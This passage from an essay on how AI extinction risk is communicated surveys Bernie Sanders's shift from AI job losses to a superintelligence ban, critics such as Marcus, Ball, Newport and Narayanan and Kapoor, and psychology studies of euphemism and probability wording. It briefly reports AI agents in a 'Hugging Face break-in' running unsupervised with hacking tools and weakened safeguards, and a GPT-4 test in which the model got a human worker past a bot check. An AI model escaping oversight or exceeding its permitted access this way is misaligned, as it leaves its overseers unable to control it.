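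*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a version of this path in which AI pushes people out of paid work until they can't afford what they need to survive. On this account, a translator with no clients is an early sign of the danger, so talking about that person's job is part of talking about the danger. But retraining wouldn't help much, because AI could take the next job too. People would need a lasting source of income and power that didn't depend on being useful to an employer.

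*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios like the one in this argument for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. A technical dead end would stop this process, and an election might too, since unemployed people can still vote. The argument also covers only a gradual loss of control. A superintelligence that seized control within weeks would not need to take anyone's job first, and someone who had heard only about jobs would be unprepared for it.

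People can believe in gradual disempowerment without thinking that jobs are the right place to start. David Krueger, who worked on the original argument, thinks extinction could come quickly or gradually and may be more likely than not. Krueger (2026) calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI and writes that all other efforts at resilience "are meaningless if humanity goes extinct".

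### Bernie Sanders on jobs and extinction

Sen. Bernie Sanders started with AI's threat to jobs and within a year was proposing to ban superintelligence. In October 2025 his office warned that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs. *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* included a 32-hour week with no loss of pay among its remedies.

By February 2026 he was warning of both dangers. In his speech that month he spent much longer on jobs, but he also said that superintelligent AI could escape human control and "pose an existential threat to the human race". Unlike Kamala Harris in 2023, he used "existential" in its strong sense, explaining that people "could actually lose control over the planet".

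At that stage, he proposed to stop building data centres. The bill he introduced in March with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), cites both forecasts of job losses and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction. It would let construction resume only after Congress had passed laws to protect workers, electricity bills, privacy and "the future of humanity", among other things. The bill applies the coalition argument and has the same weakness, because Congress could settle the question of electricity bills, drop the rest and let construction resume.

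In a later Wall Street Journal article, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Sanders asked six times how the country could "rush forward". The questions began with jobs and ended with extinction, which came straight after electricity, water and the environment. A hurried reader could have taken extinction for one more complaint on a long list. In June he returned to the economy and proposed paying Americans $1,000 a year from a government stake in AI companies.

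After the Hugging Face break-in, his emphasis shifted away from jobs. Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on August 10 about loss of control and biological weapons, without mentioning jobs, and asked them to pause. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from September 3, doesn't mention jobs either. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. According to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill's definition of superintelligence includes any system able to plan and carry out "the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". Sanders was now proposing a remedy for extinction instead of only mentioning it at the end of a list.

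On December 2, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. He spoke of "the possible loss of many millions of jobs" (Gioino, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, 2026) and warned that AI "could potentially wipe out all of humanity" (Common Dreams, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026). He expected people to call him an alarmist and answered that he would "rather be safe than sorry". Only a president can formally declare a national emergency. Sanders's own bill had not moved since it went to a Senate committee in September, and he plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both chambers.

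Sanders shows that a politician can talk about both jobs and extinction without neglecting either. His example is less useful as evidence that people who start with jobs will come to worry about extinction on their own. In February he said that Hinton and other experts had told him there was a real chance of losing control to AI, so their plain speaking probably helped persuade him. His bill's lack of progress is weak evidence about the effect of his wording, because Republicans, who then controlled Congress, had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

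### Emphasis and concealment

Every speaker has to choose what to say first, so starting with jobs and limited harms is not in itself dishonest, though people who think softer wording hides the danger may still see it that way. Speakers who believe AI could cause human extinction do mislead the public if they never mention it, even if everything they say about smaller harms is true. A surveyor who knows that a house's foundations are crumbling deceives the buyer in the same way by reporting only the damp.

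The same distinction applies to AI. Leading with jobs is honest if listeners can easily learn what else the speaker fears and the speaker answers plainly when asked. Dario Amodei met this standard by pointing senators to his written testimony. Sanders meets it too. His Fox News article, *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, opens by telling readers that AI will probably take their jobs, but his fear of extinction is in the Congressional Record. ControlAI and Pause AI signed a declaration alongside trade unions, but this doesn't hide their aims, which anyone can look up.

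Starting with jobs and limited harms becomes misleading when a speaker dodges a direct question, as Sam Altman did at his first Senate hearing. It is also misleading to tell people that jobs are the main danger while privately believing that everyone may die, or to ask people to support a rule while hiding a reason that might change their minds. A candidate who fears extinction but talks only about jobs and children throughout a campaign, while planning to vote for a ban on superintelligence, has concealed something voters would want to know.

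Speakers are also dishonest if they claim to worry about jobs only because that message did well in a focus group. Message testing makes this tempting because it measures what listeners like to hear, not whether the speaker believes it.

Janet's method is harder to judge because it takes time. A viewer who watches for a month may hear only about work. That seems fair if Janet does move on to the existential risk and gives her real estimate to any viewer who asks about it on the first day. If she kept deciding that her audience wasn't ready, the delay would eventually become concealment, though she never planned it.

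## The view that talk of extinction is what misleads

People can disagree about softening the extinction claim while agreeing that the danger is real. Some critics think it isn't real, or is too remote to plan around. If they are right, a minister who talks about fraud and deepfakes is describing AI's dangers accurately, not softening them, and "kill us all" is the misleading phrase. A reporter who changed that phrase to "threaten human life" would still have misquoted Jacob Coxon, but would have given readers a better idea of the risk.

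These critics share a concern with harms that already exist, but they don't all think jobs are the right subject. Futurism describes a Fortune article in which Gary Marcus argued that AI isn't coming for anyone's job anytime soon. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, points to data centres and AI in war, while Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, thinks the greater threat is environmental.

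Critics often treat three claims as one: that extinction is very unlikely, that AI companies profit from being feared, and that the fear serves to shape regulation. Each could be true without the others. For example, a company can profit from a correct warning, and a forecast of extinction can be unfounded even if the forecaster loses money by making it.

### Gary Marcus on what insiders know

Marcus was kinder to Coxon than many critics were, and objected to people calling Coxon an entry-level employee or, without real evidence, a Democratic operative. He accepted that Coxon could testify to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, but saw less reason to think those people understand how the world works outside their technical field. Whether a machine could kill everyone depends partly on how wars work, and Marcus thinks people who predict extinction know nothing about that.

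Marcus expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, but he says someone still has to explain how a superintelligent machine with a motive to take over would cause the death of every human being, and he has never seen anyone do this well. In his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he found it useful as a call to take AI risk seriously but unconvincing on how extinction would happen.

Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that you can predict that a chess champion will beat you without knowing which moves they will make. That reply works if a conflict with AI resembles chess, where the stronger player nearly always wins, but in real wars supplies, distance and luck also matter. Marcus's objection is therefore a good argument against being nearly certain that everyone will die. It is a weaker reason not to worry, because a disaster that left a few thousand survivors would call for much the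 same precautions.

His other complaint, which would apply even if the warnings were true, is that a decade of extinction talk has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. He says venture capitalists "toss in billions more" after every warning, while the safety research funded by the same movement has not solved the core problem. He gives no figures that separate the effect of warnings from that of better products. But his view has some support, because people who feared dangerous AI helped to found both OpenAI and Anthropic.

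### Philip Ball on framing and responsibility

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the British science writer Philip Ball (2026) says he thinks Coxon and Evan Hubinger acted in good faith, and blames journalists for not questioning them. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, Coxon pointed to the Hugging Face break-in, and Ball thought the interviewer should have asked whether that was all he had. Nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at a figure of more than 10%, which Ball thought was "plucked out of thin air". He thinks journalists are just as gullible about good news, such as Demis Hassabis's forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so.

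Ball also thinks talk of AI "going rogue" takes the blame away from companies. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left its model a route to the internet. Staff could have switched the system off at any time if they had been watching. Ball therefore sees the break-in as a case of poor company security, which a government can deal with through ordinary law.

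This is a fair correction to much of the coverage, but negligence and loss of control can occur together. An off switch is little use if nobody is monitoring the system, and people who fear extinction also expect companies in a hurry to be careless.

Ball went further a month later in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, published in the magazine Prospect. He wrote that the real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". He argues that technology companies have spent years promoting a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else can understand, so the public now trusts those men about the dangers too. He may well be right about why people believed Coxon so readily, but whether the framing is misleading depends on the facts. If Hubinger's estimate is roughly correct, extinction belongs at the centre of the story, whoever put it there. Ball also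 mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking's warnings, neither of which came from an AI company, so the industry can't have invented the story by itself.

### Cal Newport on agents and ideology

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport tries to identify exactly which machines the Anthropic researchers were afraid of. He explains that an AI agent is an ordinary program running in a loop. The program sends a language model a description of the goal and current situation, carries out the next step in the model's output, and repeats the process with the new situation. Millions of programmers use such agents safely. Newport notes that OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records of coding agents at work and found no high-severity incidents.

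Four things set the agents behind the summer's break-ins apart: hacking tools, a model without its usual refusals, few or no checks on what they could do, and days to run unsupervised. Newport thinks companies should stop making this kind of agent more powerful, and that they would lose almost no revenue by stopping.

In a follow-up, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic can't build superintelligence and are "many, many key technical innovations away" from it. He predicted "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". He compared the Hugging Face experiment to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway and hoping that one would avoid crashing for long enough to win a navigation contest.

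Newport's description is useful because a legislator could write a rule about unsupervised agents with hacking tools much more easily than one about "AI". But we can infer little about what an agent can do from the simplicity of the loop, because the ability is in the model that the program calls. Long unsupervised runs are also a bigger part of the business than the narrow sideline he describes. By late 2026, leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and customers pay for that, so companies would lose revenue by giving it up. He also doesn't name the missing innovations, so it is hard to tell whether the latest systems have any of them.

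He ends by suggesting that Congress step in. Someone who fears extinction could support the same rule, even though Newport considers that fear absurd.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a broader alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean something like electricity or the internet, which changed the world but did not act on their own. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

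They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building products with them, and people's and organisations' decisions to use those products. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move. For example, a hospital that buys a better diagnostic model still has to test it, train its staff and satisfy regulators. They therefore expect the largest economic effects to take decades. They think superintelligence, as usually described, is an incoherent idea. They also think people will stay in control of AI, and that controlling it will make up more and more of human work. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They present this as the most likely course of events and give no probabilities.

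Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt sudden mass unemployment, but it doesn't protect anyone from an attack. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the May 2026 update from the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes this point. It agrees that people may misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and notes that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. It recommends resilience, meaning defences that work wherever an attack comes from, such as security testing for hospitals and power grids and better screening of orders for synthetic biology. It argues that restrictions on the models themselves are brittle, because rivals can match the best models within months.

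The same gap exists for loss of control. An AI that escaped its developer could act whether or not customers such as hospitals had adopted it, so slow adoption is no reassurance. On this danger, their case depends on the claim that people can keep control of AI without technical breakthroughs, and on their doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) tested part of that doubt in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Their team gave leading AI agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with thousands of dollars and six days to work on them. The papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. Both agents stopped before spending half their budget for using AI models, and they ignored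 explicit instructions about how to divide their time.

If agents can speed up only some parts of research, even a hundredfold, the remaining parts limit the overall pace. The authors call their findings tentative and note that two papers are a small sample, that the reviewers knew an AI had written the work, and that their own well-known position could have influenced the findings. AI has since proved famous open conjectures in mathematics. This doesn't directly contradict the authors, because they expect fast progress where success is easy to verify, and a computer can check a proof. But AI can now make original discoveries in a much larger area than when they first wrote.

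They also predicted in the 2025 essay that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that both predictions are already false or soon will be.

### Whether extinction is very unlikely

To show that extinction is very unlikely, critics need a good reason to think that at least one step necessary for it will not happen. Evidence that AI research had hit a lasting barrier would help, and so would a reliable method for checking a system's aims or a long record of powerful agents working unsupervised without evading control.

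*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) is one of the fullest attempts to show that AI is unlikely to cause human extinction. It argues that one species usually wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and that AI can do none of these on its own. AI depends on people to mine metals, run power stations and make chips, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep people alive. Before it could do without them, somebody would have to automate the whole supply chain. That would take a long time because robots improve more slowly than software, and people could intervene at each stage.

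The essay also listed AI's weaknesses at the time, such as being easily fooled and missing causal inferences. These are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026, but the argument doesn't rely on them because it assumes superintelligence for the sake of discussion. A better argument is that AI depends on human labour, which is still true today. But this dependence gives a hostile AI a reason to wait only until it no longer needs people, and companies have a strong incentive to automate the work that keeps people necessary.

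Richards and colleagues compare extinction talk to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite punishment, however improbable, outweighs everything else. That is a fair objection to someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a billion and still wants to make preventing it a global priority. But Hubinger thinks the chance is above one in ten, and ordinary prudence justifies precautions against a risk that large.

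Nobody can check these estimates against a record of past extinctions. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list a 2024 essay in which they argue that such probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy. That is a sound objection to treating 10% as a measurement. But "extremely unlikely" is also an estimate, and critics who use it have no better data.

People who doubt that AI will cause human extinction can still support safety work. Richards and colleagues want research on existential risk to continue, but not as a global priority. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) also distinguishes AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander. The dispute has become bitter. Alexander (2026) called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*.

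### Whether companies profit from being feared

Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that fear is good marketing: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". Serazio notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering stock market listings worth a trillion dollars, and investors want the most powerful technology for that money.

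Critics often start with GPT-2, a text generator. In February 2019, OpenAI announced that it would not release the full version because people might use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. The press called it too dangerous to release. The following month OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI released the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. These events fit the claim that such warnings are marketing, but they don't show that the warning brought in the money, and the warning wasn't about extinction. A false alarm about a weak model is also poor evidence about much stronger ones.

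Anthropic made a similar decision on April 7, 2026, when it said it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of the model's large increase in capabilities. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes that announcement as part of a trend of AI executives calling their own products dangerous. Anthropic may have enjoyed the publicity, but this time outside evidence supports the warning. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview was the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network.

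Companies can also make a true story scarier by leaving things out. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) discusses a story from OpenAI's published safety description of GPT-4, in which the model got a human worker to solve a test designed to keep out bots. OpenAI's version left out the prompts and interventions people had used to help the model. The omission made the model look more independent than it was, whether or not OpenAI meant it as advertising. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and others have since repeated the story to large audiences.

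In June 2026, Newport's *Dear AI Companies* called this style of publicity "doom trolling" and compared it to Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that the companies must stop work at once if they believe their warnings, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people for money. In 2023, Marcus asked why anyone who believed in the risk would work on the technology, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). He had signed that year's open letter calling for a pause but not the extinction statement.

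A third possibility is that people at the companies believe the danger is real but also believe that somebody worse will build the technology if they don't. They may be sincere about this even if it is a terrible reason. By September, Newport had come to a similar view. He wrote that the more he talked to sources connected to the companies, the more he believed that futurist ideas drove much of their irresponsible behaviour. This is the strongest evidence against the marketing claim in anything he has written on the subject, because he has no wish to defend the companies.

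Internal documents showing plans to use fear to raise money, or an experiment in which investors valued a company more highly after reading its warnings, would be better evidence for the claim, but the critics offer neither. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes including entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. So when companies pay to advertise to the public, they seem to promise help with ordinary life. Fear could still impress investors, who are a different audience. But industries that know their products are dangerous have usually denied the danger, as tobacco companies did.

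According to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, David Krueger helped set up one of the first government institutes on AI risk, in Britain. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it was "demonstrably false" that concerns about AI risk are a corporate publicity stunt. The concerns go back decades, he said in the transcript on openparliament.ca, to long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. Because the concerns are older than the companies, the companies can't be their source, though this doesn't show that the concerns are correct.

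Many people who voice the fear also have no AI product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak more freely, and MIRI wants governments to shut down the companies' main business. They may still have financial interests, since books bring in money and nonprofits need donations, and Marcus thinks people who predict extinction have raised close to a billion dollars. But someone marketing AI companies would hardly call for shutting them down. People in the industry also disagree about the risk. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* was co-written by a vice president at Google.

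Company insiders may know something the public doesn't. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that they work with models weeks before release and see early data on future ones months in advance. Outsiders can't easily check what insiders know, which is a reason for independent testing.

A warning can be true even if the speaker profits from it. A company that sells flood insurance benefits when people worry about floods, but the risk of flooding is still real. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, accept that Amodei, Altman and Musk may have self-serving reasons for wanting to slow AI down, but think that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. A speaker's motive is a good reason to look for evidence from someone else, but not a reason to dismiss the warning.

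### Whether the fear serves to shape regulation

Critics disagree about what AI companies want from regulators. Some think the companies use fear to keep rules away. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts them with cigarette executives, who decided in December 1953 to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He thinks AI companies instead defend themselves by flooding the debate with possible future risks. Other critics think the companies want rules that are too expensive for smaller rivals. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes a story that could serve either purpose, in which superintelligence is inevitable and only its makers can keep humanity safe.

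Lobbying records would be the best evidence. If companies supported rules on superintelligence while working to defeat rules on fraud, copyright or bias, that would suggest they were using the first to avoid the second. Support for licences that only they could afford would suggest they were trying to shut out competitors. Protecting against extinction could conflict with preventing other harms. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on publishing models and training data, which would make sense against a rogue AI but would also make AI less transparent and monopolies harder to prevent.

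Altman's record doesn't fully fit either version. He favoured licensing in 2023 and opposed it in 2025. Both positions could be self-interested, since a licence can protect a market leader but can also slow it down when it is racing rivals. But he didn't bring up extinction at either Senate hearing. Krueger argues that chief executives are scared of what they are building and want somebody to step in and defuse the race, but generally don't believe that anyone can.

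The comparison with tobacco also has a weakness, because cigarette companies asked for more research so that governments would wait, whereas many people who warn of extinction want governments to act immediately and stop AI companies from building their most ambitious product. A legislator who followed their advice would pass much stricter rules than the critics are asking for.

Extinction talk could still weaken regulation even if nobody planned it and executives were sincere. Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert whom Ball cites, says that claims about existential threats may create a convenient smokescreen for real dangers, "whether intentionally or not", in Ball's words. This argument depends on extinction talk making people less attentive to fraud or bias, which researchers can test.

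## What softened wording does to people's judgement

All three views of the rewording assume that words change what listeners conclude. If "significant harm" and "human extinction" gave people the same idea of AI, people would have little reason to object to either phrase. Psychologists have tested parts of this assumption, but mostly with texts about violence, meat, climate change and charity.

### Euphemisms that people don't take for lies

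The closest experiments on euphemism come from Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling the narrative*. In four studies, 1,906 people in the United States read short descriptions of what somebody had done, which used either an agreeable term, such as "enhanced interrogation", or a disagreeable one, such as "torture". Kara-Yakoubian (2021), in *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*, gives a more everyday example, in which a woman works at either a "meat processing plant" or a "slaughterhouse".

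In *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (Walker, 2023), participants judged an action more favourably when they read the agreeable term for it. In the first two studies, they also rated how true and how deceptive each description was, and whether it was strictly speaking a lie, and found both kinds of description largely truthful. In the third study, they rated speakers who used these terms as considerably more moral and trustworthy than liars. In the fourth study, the choice of term had less influence on participants who were also given the facts of the event, but it still had some.

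If this carries over to AI, a speaker can make listeners less worried without damaging their own reputation as a lie would, and listeners who notice nothing wrong have no reason to ask for the stronger version. The effect would be greatest on the people who know least about the subject, including most of the lawmakers ControlAI briefed.

But Walker's participants were judging fictional people, and they didn't know who was speaking. The senators who heard Sam Altman in 2023 knew that he ran an AI company, and Gary Marcus had just pointed out that Altman hadn't told them his worst fear. The participants also judged actions, whereas extinction is an event that may never happen, so the findings apply more directly to descriptions of what AI companies do, such as "gambling with our lives" or "developing advanced AI". If people judge an action differently depending on which of two terms describes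 it, that doesn't show which term changed their judgement. Perhaps "enhanced interrogation" made participants too lenient, or "torture" made them harsher. Critics who think "kill us all" is the misleading phrase could therefore cite the same experiments.

Listeners' trust in a speaker also depends on their own loyalties. Across eight experiments with 4,828 people, Walker's dissertation found that Democrats and Republicans trusted speakers who used their own side's terms, such as "expand voting rights" or "reduce election security", more than speakers who described the same event neutrally. They distrusted speakers who used the other side's terms. People who fear extinction and people who scoff at it may likewise find their own side's terms honest and the other side's manipulative, although Walker didn't test this.

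Sometimes a euphemism makes no detectable difference to people's judgement. *Pork Or Pig?* reports two randomised trials that Faunalytics, an animal advocacy research group, ran in 2018 with 775 and 799 people. Faunalytics asked some participants how much "beef" and "pork" they ate, and others how much "cow" and "pig". All of them then rated their agreement with a statement about animal welfare. The two groups' average ratings were 4.09 and 4.10 out of five in the first trial, and 4.60 and 4.67 out of seven in the second, which used a more demanding statement. Faunalytics had expected a difference, and each trial had an 80% chance of detecting a small one.

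The most likely explanation is that participants already knew pork comes from pigs, so the blunter word gave them no new information. "Significant harm" is different, because a listener can't tell from it that the speaker means extinction. The change in wording was also small, since the terms appeared only in the question about diet. Faunalytics mentions earlier research in which "cow" and "pig" on a menu made people less willing to eat meat, so plain words may have more effect when people are making a choice.

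*The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) reports the size of framing effects from several meta-analyses. One meta-analysis covered studies of moral reasoning that compared positive and negative descriptions of the same facts. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, which fell to 0.22 after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer striking results. This is a small effect. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person who had read the more favourable wording would give the more favourable answer about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if wording had no effect.

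These experiments keep the facts the same, whereas replacing "extinction" with "significant harm" removes a fact, so its effect could well be larger. Flusberg and colleagues argue that framing effects are often a sensible response to messages that carry different information. On this account, a listener who relaxes after hearing about "significant harm" is reacting sensibly, because the speaker has described what sounds like a smaller danger.

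### Putting a small chance into words

Speakers who do name extinction often attach a phrase such as "unlikely" or "a small but real chance". The best evidence on how people read such phrases comes from research on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The panel officially defines each of its probability terms. "Very unlikely", for example, means a chance below 10%.

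Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community to read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimate the probability each was meant to convey. Some saw only the sentences, some could also open a table of the official meanings of the probability terms, and others saw a range of numbers beside each term.

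| Term | Official meaning | Median estimate, no numbers in the sentence | Median estimate, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentences contained no numbers, the median volunteer gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability, about one in three. A quarter of the volunteers thought "very likely" meant less than 70%. The table of official meanings helped only a little. Printing the ranges in the sentences helped more, but 41% of estimates still fell outside the official range, down from 53%.

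*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a later study that found the same pattern across 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 responses. In every sample, people read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than it intended, and adding numbers beside the words brought their interpretations closer to the official meanings. Budescu thinks the IPCC is partly responsible, because its ranges for the extreme terms are much narrower than in ordinary usage.

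Probability words can make the risk of extinction from AI sound larger as well as smaller. A scientist who puts the risk at 1% and calls it "very unlikely" may leave an audience thinking it is about 33%. A MIRI researcher who puts it at 95% and calls it "very likely" may leave them thinking it is 86%. The two estimates would then sound much closer together than they are, and the sceptic would have made the risk sound greater than they believe it to be.

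Softened wording may make people pay less attention to a risk. Juanchich (2020) explains that negative terms such as "unlikely" focus attention on an event not happening and the reasons why it won't. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues compared such terms with positive ones such as "a small probability" in eight experiments with 4,150 people. Participants thought the negative terms reflected less agreement among scientists. According to the University of Essex's *Public trust in science undermined by IPCC risk language* (2025), "a small chance" instead makes people think about why the event might occur and gives them more confidence in the prediction. Juanchich, the lead researcher, argued that communities can't safely ignore a 20% chance of an extreme rise in sea level, yet calling it "unlikely" may make them less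 willing to prepare.

"A small but real chance" is a positive phrase, so it should make listeners think about how AI might kill everyone, while Rishi Sunak's "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" should make them think about why it won't. Neither phrase gives a probability, so someone who means 2% could use either as easily as someone who means 15%.

"Could" is vaguer still, because it rules out only the impossible. Jacob Coxon's claim that AI "could kill us all" is true whether the chance is one in a thousand or nine in ten. Budescu and colleagues didn't test the word, but listeners who want a number have to supply it themselves, probably from the speaker's tone and what they already believed.

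A number beside the phrase is the obvious remedy, provided the event is also clear. Budescu and colleagues found that people gave "likely" a higher probability when it described a vague event, the "most extreme hot nights", than a contribution of four metres to sea level, though other differences between the sentences may have contributed. The researchers recommend defining an event as precisely as possible before attaching a probability to it. For example, "a 10% chance that every human dies" gives both the number and the event.

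### Why larger numbers of deaths don't feel much worse

A listener who knows exactly how many people might die may still not feel the size of the number. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* describes feeling as something like an on/off switch that responds to images and stories but little to quantity. *Frozen by stress* cites an experiment by Hsee and Rottenstreich on donations to save pandas. When the presentation aroused emotion, people offered about as much to save one panda as to save four.

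The same review mentions a study in which reminders of death made people less sensitive to quantity. This complicates the case for blunt language, because a vivid warning may arouse more emotion than a mild one and still leave listeners unable to feel the difference between thousands of deaths and human extinction.

More victims can even reduce the reaction. In *A Sorrow Shared Is a Sorrow Halved*, participants judged a wrong against several people as less severe and less immoral than the same wrong against one person. They did so even when they were victims themselves, because knowing that others had suffered too made their own suffering seem smaller. Extinction would affect everyone, but the wrongs in these experiments were far smaller, so the finding may not apply to it. *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk* (Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler, 2026) reports a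 related pattern in the brain for deaths in foreign countries, but a weaker neural response doesn't necessarily mean a different judgement.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could correct for this. The researchers asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction this century would have to be for governments to make preventing it their highest priority. A randomly chosen group first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. That group's median answer for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the rest.

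The comparison with a city made the scale easier to grasp, and people halved the chance they would tolerate. All of humanity is about 8,000 cities of that size, so the change was small compared with the difference in deaths. The comparison also had no detectable effect on what people wanted governments to do. On a scale from −3 (strongly favouring present problems such as healthcare and education) to +3 (strongly favouring preventing extinction), the people who had considered the city averaged 0.64 and the rest 0.54.

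Coleman and colleagues then studied another 568 people and gave some of them 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. Most of those trained passed the practice questions, but the trained group's priorities were no different from the untrained group's. The trained group's median estimate of the chance of extinction was lower, at 5% compared with 12%. The researchers suspect that people's priorities are relatively fixed. If so, a clearer description of the danger could correct what people believe about it without changing what they ask politicians to do.

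The way a question presents extinction may matter more. When Coleman and colleagues asked about it alone, 63% of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. Another sample ranked it sixth of eight issues on average, after healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The samples were nearly two years apart, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the results fit the suspicion that extinction seems less urgent when a speaker lists it with more familiar problems.

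### Whether people see extinction as uniquely bad

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a way to find out what people think is bad about extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted it for a series of experiments. Participants compared three outcomes:

- A: there is no catastrophe.
- B: a catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
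- C: a catastrophe immediately kills 100% of the world's population.

Nearly everyone ranks A as the best and C as the worst. The question is whether the difference between A and B is greater than the difference between B and C. Going from A to B adds four times as many deaths as going from B to C. But humanity can recover from B and go on for a very long time, whereas C ends its future. People who think the difference between B and C is greater see extinction as uniquely bad. Parfit held this view and expected most people to disagree with him.

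He was right about that. In a British sample, 257 people saw the basic version. Of the 213 who ranked the outcomes as expected, only 50 thought the step from B to C was greater. Other randomly chosen groups saw altered versions, and Schubert and colleagues repeated the experiment in the United States.

| Version | Britain: extinction uniquely bad | United States: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
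| Basic version | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Basic version with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and far happier future | 77% | 67% |

The altered versions suggest why most people answered as they did. Participants who read about zebras or infertility had less immediate human death to think about, and more of them noticed what the loss of a whole species would mean. The reminder roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, but it also specified what to consider, and some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. All these differences from the basic version were statistically significant except the one for the infertility version in the United States sample. In a third sample, of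 Oxford students, the share who found extinction uniquely bad was 37% in the basic version and 77% in the happy-future version.

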